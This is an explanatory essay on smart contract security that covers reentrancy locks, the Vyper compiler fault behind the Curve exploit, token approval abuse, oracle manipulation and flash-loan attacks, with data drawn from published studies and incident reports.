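The Vyper language has a built-in lock against reentrancy. Programmers mark functions as non-reentrant and name the lock, and functions with the same lock name are supposed to share one lock. From version 0.2.15, released in July 2021, the compiler gave every function a separate lock even when the names matched. The lock still stopped a function from being called again while it was running, but it didn't stop a call to another function with the same lock name. *CVE-2023-39363*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 as affected.

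Vyper's developers introduced the fault while trying to repair the locks. According to Vyper's account, they had withdrawn the previous release after a user reported failing lock tests. The compiler had put a lock and a vault's management fee in the same storage location, so each could overwrite the other. In fixing this, they removed the code that checked whether a name already had a lock. Lock names exist only to protect several functions together, but Vyper had no test for that case.

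Version 0.3.1 fixed the fault later in 2021, and the developers added the missing test. But in the first part of the fix, they described the problem as wasted storage space. They didn't realise what the fault meant for contracts already in use and did not warn the projects that ran them. Those contracts kept their faulty locks, because a new compiler does not change code already on the blockchain.

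On July 30, 2023, attackers used the fault against four pools on Curve, an exchange for crypto tokens. These pools paid out withdrawn ether before they finished updating their records. The contract receiving the ether could then call the deposit function, which relied on out-of-date totals and issued far too many new shares in the pool. The source code put the same named lock on both functions, so a reader would have thought they were protected. Even the compiler's storage report showed one lock per name. Pools that held wrapped ether, a token version of ether whose transfers do not run the recipient's code, were unaffected.

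The four pools lost about $62 million at the prices of the day, including $5.4 million that a friendly hacker took from one pool and soon returned. Blockworks' *Curve suffers $70M exploit, but damage contained* put the total at over $70 million. Curve said in August that about 70% of the affected funds had been recovered, according to *Several Liquidity Pools Exploited for Nearly $60 Million* (2023).

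This was a failure of one implementation, not of locking as a method. But a lock depends on the compiler that produces it, and the projects could hardly have found the fault by reading their own code. According to Vyper's account, attackers could profit from the fault only where a contract made an external call before finishing its updates. A contract that also followed checks-effects-interactions would have had a second defence. Vyper says the Curve pools had to send ether before some of their updates, which left them dependent on the lock.

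### Queued messages

Reentrancy requires one contract to pause in the middle of a function while another runs. Sills proposes removing the pause with an "eventual send", in which a program puts a message in a queue, immediately receives a promise (an object that stands for the future answer), and carries on. The recipient handles the message only after the sender's current step has ended. The idea was central to E, a programming language that Miller and others created in the late 1990s, and JavaScript's promises descend from it.

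In the bank account example, the account records $3,900, queues a notice to each listener and finishes. The finance application receives its notice and queues a deposit. The web page receives its notice and displays $3,900. The account processes the deposit only after both notices have been handled. It then records $4,900 and queues two more notices, so the page ends with the correct balance.

Sills claims that eventual sends eliminate all "interleaving hazards", faults that arise when one operation runs in the middle of another. She notes that a 2015 review of Ethereum by the security firm Least Authority recommended switching to eventual sends before the attack on The DAO. She accepts that asynchronous programs are harder to debug and that contracts may need several rounds of messages to do what one call does now. Programs can avoid some of that delay by sending further messages to a promise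 before the answer arrives.

Some blockchains already work through queued messages, and their contracts have still had reentrancy faults. A 2025 study of three such blockchains, the Internet Computer, NEAR and MultiversX, reported that reviewers had examined 15 of the most critical Internet Computer contracts before release and found reentrancy faults of medium or high severity in 10. Expert programmers had written these contracts, and the potential damage ran to tens of millions of dollars. According to the study, asynchronous messages make such faults easier to introduce. But the reviews did not compare these contracts with similar ones written for Ethereum, so they cannot show which model produces more faults.

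Sills and the study can both be right because they address different guarantees. A queue guarantees that nothing interrupts a single step, but most useful operations take more than one. A contract sends a request in one step and handles the reply in another, and other messages can arrive in between. *Reentrancy Attacks*, a page in the NEAR blockchain's documentation, warns that anyone can run any of a contract's public functions during this gap.

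Suppose a depositor with a balance of 10 requests a withdrawal. The contract first checks the balance and sends a payment message, then sets the balance to zero after the payment has gone through. If another withdrawal request arrives between these two steps, the contract still finds a balance of 10 and pays again. Neither step is interrupted, but after the first, the recorded balance is no longer a safe basis for another payment. Two ordinary requests close together are enough to cause this here, whereas on Ethereum the attacker would need a contract that calls back during the payment.

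The contract could set the balance to zero in the first step, following checks-effects-interactions. But if the payment then fails, the blockchain will not undo that step, because it has already taken effect. The programmer has to write and test code for the contract to restore the 10 itself. A lock that lasts until the reply arrives would also work, but it would keep other users out in the meantime.

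Eventual sends therefore prevent the kind of interruption that The DAO's attacker used, but Sills's broader claim goes too far, because one operation can still run between the steps of another. Cecchetti and colleagues criticise Scilla, a contract language that queues requests, because it places no constraints on multiple requests and so cannot detect or prevent faults like the one in Uniswap.

### SeRIF

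Cecchetti and colleagues' own solution is SeRIF, a small programming language whose type system checks for dangerous reentrancy before a program runs. A type system is a set of rules a compiler uses to accept or reject code. SeRIF labels code and data with the integrity levels from the trust definition of reentrancy. Less trusted information may not influence more trusted information unless the programmer explicitly allows it.

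A public contract, such as an exchange, constantly has to let strangers make calls that change its trusted records. When a SeRIF function accepts such a call, it raises the integrity of the execution and locks that level until the call returns. During that time, untrusted code cannot enter any other function trusted at the same level, even in another contract.

When the compiler can prove that nothing will violate the lock, as it often can, the protection needs no flag and adds no run-time overhead. When it can't, the programmer has to add a run-time lock. In the Uniswap example, the programmer can declare that a token's transfer function never calls untrusted code, and the compiler will reject any trusted token that violates this declaration. Otherwise, the exchange has to hold a run-time lock during the transfer.

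The main theorem is that SeRIF programs meet Cecchetti and colleagues' definition of secure reentrancy, even if an attacker replaces all the untrusted code. The proof first shows that the rules permit only tail reentrancy, in which the interrupted function has no trusted work left to do. It then shows that the calls could have taken place one after another with the same result.

The theorem holds only if all the trusted code follows the rules. It doesn't establish that a program does what its author intended. If an exchange miscalculates prices in ordinary sales, SeRIF guarantees only that reentrancy will not make the calculation worse.

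SeRIF also permits the harmless reentrancy that Town Crier, the outside-data service, relies on. For example, a customer's contract can use Town Crier as an alarm clock and, when the alert arrives, request another in two hours if it needs to wait longer. A lock on the whole Town Crier contract would block that second request.

SeRIF's compiler accepts the Town Crier service without a run-time lock. After closing a request, Town Crier pays the fee to its own wallet and then calls the customer. The wallet is a fixed address with no code, so it cannot make calls. The call to the customer comes last, so a new request made during that call cannot interfere with unfinished work.

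SeRIF's rules are stricter when a program calls unknown code and still has trusted work to do afterwards. The program must hold a run-time lock during the call, because SeRIF treats the unknown code's promise not to call back as no more trustworthy than the code itself. The key-value store that runs a caller's function and then writes the result to memory would need this lock, which would stop the function from clearing the store before the write. No lock is necessary if the call to unknown code is the last step.

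Cecchetti and colleagues tested a prototype on 11 versions of four applications, including one modelled on The DAO but split across several contracts. It rejected all five vulnerable versions and accepted all six secure ones, taking two to seven seconds for each. The longest program had only 133 lines, and about 13% of its lines needed labels that the compiler had no obvious way to infer. These results are good evidence that the rules can separate safe from unsafe reentrancy, but they show little about how the rules would work in a large application. The proof also covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and Cecchetti and colleagues leave the connection with concurrent programs as an open question.

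The same group later developed a fuller contract language. In *SCIF*, Yao, Ni and colleagues present it as a protection against confused deputy attacks and badly handled errors as well as reentrancy.

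## What happens when permission to spend outlasts the task?

A reentrancy attack has to happen while a contract is in the middle of an operation, but a token approval can lead to a loss months or years after the operation it was for. The approval normally stays in force until the approved party uses it up or the owner cancels it. In 2026, attackers exploited approvals to a marketplace that had already closed.

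### How approvals work

Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20. Besides its table of balances, an ERC-20 contract keeps a table of allowances, which records how many of an owner's tokens another address, the spender, may move. Three functions change these tables:

- "transfer" moves the caller's own tokens.
- "approve" sets the allowance that the caller gives to a spender. Setting it to zero cancels the approval.
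- "transferFrom" lets a spender move an owner's tokens to any address, provided that the allowance and the owner's balance are both large enough. It then reduces both.

*Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025), a study of approvals on Ethereum, gives an example of leftover permission. Alice wants to earn interest through a lending contract. Suppose she owns 100 tokens. She allows the contract to spend all 100 but offers only 10 for lending. Bob borrows the 10 and later repays 11, including interest.

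| Step | Alice's balance | Lending contract's allowance | Tokens it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice approves 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alice offers 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob borrows 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Bob repays 11 | 101 | 90 | 90 |

The loan is over, but the lending contract can still move 90 of Alice's tokens. The token contract enforces the allowance without checking her offer of 10, which is recorded only in the lending contract.

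The amount at risk is the smaller of the two figures:

exposed tokens = min(allowance, balance)

If Alice had given an unlimited approval, all 101 tokens would be exposed, along with any she received later.

Approvals exist because the owner is often absent when an application needs to move tokens. Alice may be asleep when Bob wants to borrow. She could deposit tokens with the lending contract in advance, but she could lose the whole deposit if that contract had a fault. Ruaro and colleagues point out that with an approval, she keeps the tokens until somebody borrows them. She can also cancel the permission directly with the token contract, even if the lending service has stopped working. Approvals are safer than deposits only if the allowance is no larger than the deposit would have been, and Alice's allowance exposed 100 tokens when she would have deposited 10.

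### Why applications ask for unlimited approvals

If an application asked for exactly the amount it needed each time, the owner would have to send two transactions for every use, one to approve the spending and one to carry out the trade or loan, and pay a fee for each. With an unlimited approval, the owner pays for the approval transaction only once.

Some applications hid this choice from their users. The security firm BlockSec tested a swap on Curve for *Tradeoff Between Convenience and Security* (2021). The website asked the user to approve 10 tokens but sent the wallet a request for an unlimited amount. Curve explained that "users didn't like approving every time".

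*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found 25.4 million approval transactions on Ethereum up to the end of July 2021, of which 15.2 million, or 60%, were unlimited. The exchange Uniswap V2 alone received 35% of all approvals, and 94% of those were unlimited. Wang and colleagues also tested 22 applications and nine wallets. All 22 applications asked for unlimited approval, and only two of the applications and three of the wallets let the user choose a smaller amount.

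The researchers then examined about 1.5 million approval and spending histories from ten widely used application-token pairs. They counted a history as good practice if the owner approved only as much as the application later spent, or cancelled an unlimited approval after its last use. Only 2,475 histories, or 0.2%, met this standard. In a fifth of the histories, the owner approved an application that never moved any tokens.

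About 22% of users of three large dollar-linked tokens had both an outstanding approval and a balance. Wang and colleagues classed these users as "high risk", even if they had approved only well-tested applications. The figure therefore counts the people who could lose something if an approved application failed, without measuring how likely a failure was.

Ruaro and colleagues found 78.6 million approvals up to March 2024, more than Wang and colleagues had found, but part of the increase may come from the method. Ruaro and colleagues counted approvals logged by token contracts, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only transactions that called the approve function directly. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of browser wallets, reports 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025. Users were clearly still granting unlimited approvals, but we can't tell from this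 count alone whether such approvals had become a smaller share of the total.

### Signed permits and Permit2

Fees were a large part of the case for unlimited approvals, so developers looked for ways to approve without paying one. Under the ERC-2612 standard, the owner signs a message, called a permit, that states the spender, the amount and a deadline. Anyone can then submit the permit to the token contract, which checks the signature and sets an ordinary allowance. Because signing is free, the owner can sign for the exact amount every time. However, the token contract has to support permits, and many existing token contracts are difficult or impossible to change.

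Uniswap designed Permit2 to get around this. The owner approves the Permit2 contract in the ordinary way, usually for an unlimited amount, and then signs a separate message for each application. The application presents the message to Permit2, which uses its own allowance to move the tokens.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares what these methods enforce. The researchers ran payments and attempted abuses on local copies of deployed contract code, with 300 randomly generated payments for each test. The table gives their results for four methods, assuming the application spends the full amount the owner intended.

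| Method | Limits the total | Stops working after a deadline | Fixes the recipient | Allowance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact approval | Yes | No | No | None |
| Unlimited approval | No | No | No | To the application |
| ERC-2612 permit | Yes | No | No | None |
| Permit2 signed transfer | Yes | Yes | No | To Permit2 |

The deadline in an ERC-2612 permit only limits when somebody can submit the permit. Once the token contract has set the allowance, that allowance lasts like any other.

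A Permit2 signed transfer expires, and the application can use it only once, but it depends on the owner's allowance to Permit2, which remains in place after the payment. According to You and colleagues, thieves exploit this allowance by tricking owners into signing Permit2 messages.

With all four methods, the spender decides where the tokens go, so an attacker who gains control of the spender can redirect them. You et al. also tested signatures under another standard, EIP-3009, which the dollar token USDC supports. Such a signature specifies the recipient, the exact amount and a time window, and creates no allowance. That suits a single payment of a known size, but it would not suit Alice's loan offer, because she doesn't know who will borrow, when, or whether they will want the full 10 tokens.

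### Approving a thief

Owners can lose approved tokens in two ways, and the defences against them differ. One is to approve an address that a thief controls. In December 2021, attackers altered the website of Badger, a DeFi service, so that its users gave approvals to addresses the attackers had inserted. Wang and colleagues put the loss at $120 million, the largest of the eight incidents they list. The attackers needed control of the page that prepared users' transactions, but they didn't need a fault in Badger's contracts.

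In other cases the application itself is designed to steal. UniCat, which attracted users in 2020 by promising high returns, had a hidden function that could use their approvals to take tokens from their wallets. People who had deposited only some of their tokens could lose the rest, and users lost more than $140,000 in total.

Attacks of this kind still occur. On October 31, 2026, EconoTimes' *Kintsu Urges Wallet Users to Revoke Approvals After DNS Hijack* reported that attackers had redirected the website of Kintsu, a crypto project, to a malicious page. Kintsu urged people who had connected a wallet or signed a transaction there to cancel their approvals and move their assets.

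### Approving an honest contract that a thief can steer

The other kind of loss starts with an approval that looks sensible. Suppose Alice's lending contract has a function that forwards any instruction to any other contract, and the programmer forgot to restrict who can use it. Eve uses this function to request a transfer of 90 of Alice's tokens to herself. The token contract checks its immediate caller, the lending contract, finds that Alice has allowed it to spend 90 tokens, and makes the transfer.

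Eve never had permission to move Alice's tokens, so she used the permission Alice had given the lending contract. This makes the lending contract a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The token contract applied its rules correctly, but those rules cannot distinguish a transfer the lending contract makes for Bob's loan from one it makes for Eve.

On February 27, 2021, an attacker exploited spending permissions that users had left in place with Furucombo, an application that combines several DeFi actions into one transaction. Users had approved its main contract to spend their tokens, often without a limit. According to Revoke.cash's *Furucombo Hack*, the attacker got this contract to accept malicious code as a new version of Aave, a lending service that Furucombo trusted. The code then ran with every permission that users had given Furucombo. Wang and colleagues trace the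 fault to an address that Furucombo failed to set when it added an Aave service, which let the attacker supply one.

The attacker took about $14 million in 21 tokens. The Block's *DeFi building block service Furucombo exploited for $14M* (2021) also estimates the loss at $14 million, while Wang and colleagues estimate it at $15 million. About an hour after the attack began, Furucombo removed Aave from its list of allowed contracts, which blocked the attacker's next attempt. Furucombo later offered the victims a claim on 5 million of its own tokens, paid out over 360 days.

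An audit had not prevented the theft. The auditor, Haechi, told Rekt that the contract was within the scope of its audit but the exploit was not (*Furucombo*). Auditing the contract that holds the approvals is of limited use if that contract can run code the audit didn't cover.

Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, lost $44.5 million in January 2022, according to Wang and colleagues. Its contract relied on the permit function to check the owner's signature, even for tokens that lacked that function. The contract could therefore proceed without a valid signature, and earlier users had already approved it to spend their tokens.

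### Why the damage grows with past users

At Badger, the attackers needed each victim to approve something while the altered website was in place. But an attacker who can steer an already approved contract can target any owner whose approval is still in force. The total at risk is the exposed tokens of everyone who has approved the contract and not cancelled. It grows as an application becomes popular and doesn't fall when people stop using it. The contract's balance is a poor guide to this total because the contract may hold no money of its own, as in Alice's case.

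Better warnings can help with the first kind of failure, since an attentive owner might notice a request to approve an unfamiliar address. However, *WalletProbe* found 20 wallet extensions that assessed approvals inconsistently, for example by warning about one form of unlimited approval but not an equivalent one. Even a perfect warning system would have done little to protect Furucombo's users, because they had approved the contract they meant to approve.

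Preventing the second kind of failure is mostly up to the application's designers. Six months before the Furucombo theft, ConsenSys Diligence (2020) found a similar danger in MetaSwap, a trading service that used separate pieces of code, called adapters, for different exchanges. MetaSwap's developers could add adapters at any time, and each one ran with access to everything that users had approved. A user who had checked all the existing adapters could still lose money to a malicious one added later. MetaSwap's developers then split the work between two contracts. The first receives users' approvals and moves the tokens for a trade to the second, and only the second runs the adapter. A faulty adapter should therefore be unable to reach the rest of the user's tokens.

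### How common the weakness is

Ruaro and colleagues searched all of Ethereum for contracts that an outsider could steer in this way. They identified 424,676 addresses that had received at least one approval by March 2024, of which 410,938 were contracts. They first found 32,582 contracts with code that might let an outsider control a transferFrom call under some conditions. They then checked these against the actual state of the blockchain in March 2024, using a private copy so that nobody's tokens were at risk.

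| Result of the second check | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerable | 410 |
| Warning that needs a manual check | 2,683 |
| Protected by a restriction on who may call | 14,053 |
| Not controllable in practice | 14,441 |
| Analysis failed | 995 |

Most of the 32,582 "potentially vulnerable" contracts were therefore not dangerous under the study's conditions. The figure of 410 is more reliable, since Ruaro and colleagues examined 50 of these contracts by hand and found that all 50 were vulnerable. But it is probably too low, because they also examined 50 of the 117 contracts with the strongest warnings and established that 19 were exploitable. When they ran the method on 14 contracts that attackers had already exploited, it confirmed five, gave warnings for eight and missed one.

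Most of the vulnerable contracts put only modest sums at risk. In March 2024, the confirmed flaws exposed the tokens of 275 owners. Ruaro and colleagues estimate the potential losses at more than $3.4 million, of which two contracts account for $2.7 million. That total adds up each contract's highest potential loss over about two years, so nobody could have stolen that much on a single day. Attackers had already stolen more than $65 million in 22 known incidents since 2020, though eight of those also required other vulnerabilities.

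The uneven spread of approvals helps explain this gap. Fewer than 10% of approved addresses had more than ten approvals, while a few had several million. The number of vulnerable contracts is a poor guide to likely losses, because one flaw in a popular application can matter more than hundreds in applications that hardly anybody uses.

Permit2 does not remove the weakness either. It can check that an application has permission to move an owner's tokens, but the application may still be acting for someone other than the owner. Ruaro and colleagues found 1,178 contracts with approvals through Permit2, one of which was vulnerable. That is close to the rate of about one in a thousand for ordinary approvals, although a single case is too little to establish a rate.

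### Magic Eden

Closing a service does not cancel the approvals its users gave. In July 2026, according to BlockSec, an attacker took about $776,000 through a governance system that BarnBridge, a DeFi project, had deprecated but left active. The attacker passed a malicious proposal and drained USDC that users had approved for spending.

A larger case followed in September at the NFT marketplace Magic Eden. White, in *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH*, traced it to a flaw in how an old payment processor, Limit Break, handled approvals. Magic Eden had stopped using the processor in late 2024 and had closed the affected marketplace earlier in 2026, but the token contracts still listed the processor as an approved spender.

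The attackers took many NFTs, including 235 from one collection, and then 660 wrapped ether, worth about $1.78 million. A blockchain researcher known as 0xQuit led a rescue that took control of another 23,155 NFTs before thieves could reach them. He estimated their value at more than $5.7 million.

0xQuit said that the NFTs would go back to their owners once the owners had cancelled the approvals. Returning them sooner would have exposed them to the same flaw. The rescuers could move the NFTs, but only the owners could cancel the approvals. The safe return of thousands of NFTs thus depended on people who may have had no reason to think about Magic Eden for nearly two years.

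NFTs make it harder to limit an approval to what a task needs. The usual standard, ERC-721, lets an owner approve a spender for one item or for everything the owner has in a collection. An owner who wants to sell several items can approve each one separately or give the spender access to all their items in the collection, and the approval has to last until a buyer appears.

### What exact amounts, expiry and revocation cost

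A theft in January 2026 provides direct evidence for limiting approvals. Matcha Meta, a service that finds prices across several exchanges, had a default setting called One-Time Approval, which sent trades through a separate contract that handled allowances. About 90% of transactions used this setting. Users could turn it off and approve other trading services directly, including for unlimited amounts. On January 25, an attacker exploited the contracts of one of these services, SwapNet. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports that 18 users who had turned the setting off lost $13.43 million, and that users who had kept it on were not at risk.

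One person lost $13.34 million of that, so the other 17 lost about $90,000 between them. Users of the default had given SwapNet no allowance for an attacker to exploit, so the explanation is convincing, even though the users had chosen their own settings and Matcha Meta has an interest in presenting its default as safe.

The case also shows a limit of exact approvals. An exact approval leaves no allowance after a trade, but it exposes the full amount until the trade takes place. Matcha Meta warned that even an exact approval to SwapNet was dangerous if the user had not yet used it. The default also protected people by keeping their approvals away from SwapNet's code, much as the new MetaSwap design did with its adapters.

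Cost used to be a serious argument against approving each transaction separately. Rekt's 2021 article recommended separate approvals but conceded that they were "no small expense". That argument is now weaker, at least on cheaper networks. You et al. calculated that in November 2026 a signed token payment on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, cost about $0.00072 in fees. That would still be 13% of the median payment in their sample, about half a cent, but it is trivial for somebody trading $1,000. The owner still has to confirm an extra request for each transaction, and people who see many requests may stop reading them.

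Expiry needs less attention from the owner, because the permission ends by itself. Even a one-year limit would probably have protected Magic Eden's former users, because their old approvals would have ended well before the attack. Expiry would not have helped against the SwapNet attacker, who struck 12 blocks after a large balance became exposed. An application that waits for a borrower or a buyer also needs a deadline long enough for one to appear. The ordinary ERC-20 allowance has no expiry date, so owners can get one only through an additional system such as Permit2.

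Revocation works with every ERC-20 token, but the owner has to remember to do it and pay a fee for each approval. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, only 1.8% of approval transactions set an allowance to zero. Revocation also protects the owner only if the blockchain processes it before the theft. SwapNet took 45 minutes to pause its contracts on Base, and the attack reached another 17 users before the pauses took effect. Revoke.cash sells a service that cancels approvals automatically when it identifies an exploit, so the owner doesn't have to watch for news, but the cancellation must still go through before the attacker takes the tokens. When an application is abandoned, an owner has months to revoke but usually gets no prompt to do so.

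After the SwapNet theft, Matcha Meta removed the option to turn off One-Time Approval. It concluded that letting experienced users approve other services directly had given them too much power and weakened security. All its trades now pass through the separate allowance contract, so many people's approvals depend on one contract, as they do with Permit2. A small contract that does one thing is easier to check than an application that keeps adding integrations, but a flaw in it could expose everyone whose approval is still active.

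## How can contracts that are each sound fail together?

An owner decides whether to approve a contract, but anyone can write a contract that relies on someone else's without that person's agreement or knowledge. For example, a new contract can trade on an existing exchange, lend against the exchange's tokens or copy its prices. Developers call this composability, and it lets a small team build on services that others have already written.

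The new contract also depends on assumptions that aren't part of any interface. An interface lists the functions a contract offers and the kinds of input they accept. It doesn't guarantee that a token transfer will only move tokens, the assumption that failed in the Uniswap and Lendf.Me case, or that a reported price is hard to change. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) surveyed 181 DeFi incidents in *SoK* and found 19 in which the attacker used a contract with the expected interface but harmful code. The victims had restricted the functions' form but not their behavior. Zhou and colleagues knew of no practical way for one contract to verify another's code before calling it.

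### Prices from a trading pool

Lending contracts rely heavily on numbers from other contracts. Because nobody can force an anonymous borrower to repay, the borrower has to deposit collateral worth more than the loan. To value this collateral, the lending contract reads its price from a source called a price oracle. Some oracles are services that deliver prices from outside the blockchain. Others use the current price on an exchange that runs on the same blockchain, which avoids having to trust an outside company.

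Many of these exchanges are pools that keep the product of their two balances constant, like the Uniswap pool in the reentrancy example. The pool's quoted price is one balance divided by the other. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, and somebody buys ether with another $200,000. Ignoring fees, the pool changes as follows:

| Moment | Ether in pool | Dollars in pool | Product | Quoted price of ether |
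|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | 200,000 | 20 million | $2,000 |
| After the purchase | 50 | 400,000 | 20 million | $8,000 |

The buyer gets 50 ether at an average of $4,000 each, but the quoted price rises to $8,000 because the purchase doubles one balance and halves the other. If a purchase adds a fraction f to the pool's dollars, then:

new price = old price × (1 + f)²

The same purchase moves the price much less in a larger pool. If the pool were 100 times as large, the purchase would add only 1% to the dollars and raise the price to $2,040.20.

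This behaviour is sensible for an exchange because the rising price stops buyers from emptying the pool. But ether's value elsewhere hasn't quadrupled. If a lender relies on the pool's quoted price, its own borrower can set that price.

### Loans that last for one transaction

Moving a price this way used to take a lot of money. A flash loan is an uncollateralized loan that the borrower must repay within the same atomic transaction. The lending contract sends the money, runs the borrower's code and then checks for repayment. If the borrower has not repaid, the whole transaction fails, which undoes the loan. (Move, a newer contract language, can enforce repayment with a receipt that the borrower's code cannot discard.) The lender can therefore offer its whole pool to a stranger, with no risk of default unless the code has a fault.

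*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of these loans. Aave, which began advertising them widely in January 2020, charged 0.09%, or $180 on a $200,000 loan. The researchers counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave by September 20 of that year.

Most of them served ordinary purposes, mainly liquidation, in which somebody pays off a loan whose collateral has lost too much value, and arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between markets. In one arbitrage transaction in July 2020, a trader borrowed about $2.05 million, exchanged it for another dollar-linked token in one pool, exchanged it back in a second pool and kept about $16,000.

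### bZx

Two attacks in February 2020 made flash loans notorious. Both took money from bZx, a lending service that also let customers trade with borrowed funds.

In the first attack, on February 15, a customer put up 1,300 ether for a position five times that size on bZx. To open it, bZx sold 5,637.62 ether on Uniswap, in a pool that held only 2,817.77 ether. As a result, bZx paid 109.79 ether for each unit of WBTC, a token tied to bitcoin, compared with 36.55 before the trade. The position was then worth less than the money bZx had lent for it. The customer made about $350,000 by trading against the distorted pool, while bZx's lenders lost 2,330.86 ether.

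According to Qin and colleagues, bZx's code included a check that should have cancelled the trade, but the contracts did not invoke it properly. Uniswap worked as designed, but because bZx had an ordinary bug, this attack is a poor example of sound contracts failing together.

The second attack, three days later, is a better example. bZx accepted a dollar-linked token, sUSD, as collateral for loans of ether, and priced it using two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker's purchases moved the rate from about 268 sUSD per ether to between 106 and 109, so sUSD appeared to be worth about two and a half times as much as before. bZx lent 6,799 ether against 1,099,841 sUSD. At the undistorted rate, that collateral was worth only 4,099 ether, enough for a loan of about 2,733 ether under bZx's 150% collateral rule.

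The lenders lost about 2,700 ether. The attacker made about $635,000 in a single transaction, for a fee of $118.79. Both exchanges had carried out valid trades, and bZx had applied its collateral rule to the price it was given. But bZx wrongly assumed that prices on these two exchanges reflected the wider market, which neither exchange had guaranteed.

### Counting the failures

Zhou and colleagues estimated total losses of at least $3.24 billion on two large blockchains, Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, over the four years to April 30, 2022. They sorted the causes into five layers: the network, the blockchain's consensus process, the contract code, the design of the financial service, and outside support such as websites and key management. Faults in contract code contributed to 42% of the incidents, design faults to 40%, and faults in outside support to 30%. These figures total more than 100%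 because one incident can have several causes.

Manipulation of an on-chain price oracle was the most common type of design fault, accounting for 28 incidents (15%). Missing logic or checks within a contract's own code accounted for 24%, so failures of composition were a large part of the record but not the largest.

Auditors may also have paid less attention to design faults than to code faults. In a sample of 30 audit reports, 29 addressed faults in contract code and 19 addressed faults in design. On average, a report covered 35% of the known types of code fault but only 14% of the types of design fault. Both percentages are probably too low, because Zhou and colleagues counted a type only if the report mentioned it explicitly, but this undercounting less easily explains the difference between them.

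*Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer count. It identifies 276 attacks between October 2020 and March 2026 in which someone manipulated a figure that a contract used for a financial decision. Losses totaled about $524 million. The same weakness accounted for 91 of 1,283 serious audit findings. The paper excludes incidents that clearly belonged to another class, such as reentrancy. Its definition is broader than oracle manipulation, so comparing its count with the earlier 28 incidents would not show how fast the problem has grown.

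Wu and colleagues argue that "price manipulation" is often a misleading name, because a strange price may be only the visible result of another fault. They sort the cases by the assumption that failed:

| Assumption that failed | Example |
|---|---|
| The price is fair, current and correctly calculated | EGD Finance calculated rewards from the current price in a pool |
| The claims a service issues match the assets behind them | Onyx valued its deposit tokens by its holdings, which anyone could increase by sending it money |
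| A pool's balances change only through trades and deposits | XDK's token contract took its own tokens out of a pool |
| Figures are settled before the contract uses them | Kashi, a lending service, acted on figures it had not yet updated |

In the XDK case, from February 2026, the token contract removed some XDK from the pool whenever somebody sold the token, without removing a matching amount of the other token. These removals raised the quoted price. A better price oracle would not have fixed this, since the pool itself was losing money.

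These attacks seem to account for a modest share of recent losses. Wu and colleagues list the ten largest of 2025 and early 2026. The seven from 2025 total about $55 million, including $42 million from one exchange, GMX. The same paper cites losses of $611.3 million from all smart contract incidents in 2025, so the seven make up about 9%. That percentage is approximate because the two figures come from different collections of incidents.

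Wu and colleagues tested seven automatic tools designed to find price manipulation, and the best detected 50.4% of the attacks. Most of the tools look for patterns from earlier attacks or follow suspicious values through the code. They have no general way to identify which relationships a particular service relies on.

### A figure read halfway through an update

A contract can also get a wrong figure from a sound source if it reads the figure partway through an update. Suppose a vault holds 100 ether for the owners of 100 shares, and a lending contract accepts the shares as collateral. Somebody withdraws 50 ether. The vault cancels 50 shares, pays the ether and then updates its recorded balance. As in The DAO, the payment runs the recipient's code before the vault updates that balance.

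| Moment | Shares | Recorded ether | Reported value of one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 100 | 1 ether |
| During the payment | 50 | 100 | 2 ether |
| After the withdrawal | 50 | 50 | 1 ether |

If the recipient's code calls the lending contract during the payment, the lending contract reads the value of a share from the vault and gets twice the correct figure. This is called read-only reentrancy. Nobody changes the vault's records during the payment, so the vault ends with the right figures and the lending contract bears the loss.

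Reentrancy locks on both contracts may not stop the attack. The vault's lock often doesn't cover functions that only report a value, and the lending contract's lock doesn't help because this is the first call to it. *SmartReco* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attack works even though both applications check their callers and use locks.

In April 2022, ChainSecurity warned Curve and other affected projects about this weakness in some of Curve's pools. By March 2024, Zhang and colleagues had collected 45 cases and estimated total losses at about $30 million over three years. Their tool found 39 of the 45 with five false alarms, while two earlier tools found none. To find them, Zhang's tool had to work out which contracts belonged to which application and then test functions from different applications together.

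They also ran the tool on 123 popular applications and found 43 previously unreported cases. These put about $520,000 at risk in total, so the weakness was widespread but most cases were small.

The vault's author could prevent the attack by making the reporting function fail while the lock is on. But they have little reason to do so if the vault itself is safe, and may never have heard of the lending contract that would lose money.

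### Hydration

Attackers can sometimes change a price without trading. On December 3, 2026, an attacker took about 1,421 ether, worth $2.23 million, from Hydration, a DeFi service in the Polkadot family of blockchains. According to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, the attacker forged a price update that appeared to come from Wormhole, a service that carries data between blockchains. Hydration then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars and lent against it.

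According to a preliminary analysis in Antipov (2026), *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*, the forged price was $2 billion for one unit of an asset called SPY, and the underlying flaw was in Frontier, a component that lets blockchains of Hydration's type run contracts written for Ethereum. A reviewer could therefore have checked Hydration's lending rules and found nothing wrong. The rules depended on a price, the price on a check that the update was genuine, and the check on software from another project.

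Hydration's Withdrawal Limiter kept the loss from being much larger by holding back assets that the team later used to repay the fraudulent loans. Antipov puts these at about $4.91 million, more than twice what the attacker got away with. On December 7, one of Hydration's lending markets was still closed because of unpaid debt, and nobody had confirmed the final loss.

### Are flash loans to blame?

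Security researchers disagree about whether flash loans cause these attacks or only make them cheaper. OWASP's 2026 list treats flash loans as a danger in their own right, ranking price oracle manipulation third and "flash loan–facilitated attacks" fourth. *DeFiScreener* (2026), a study of 573 attacks, also lists flash loans and oracle manipulation as separate attack types.

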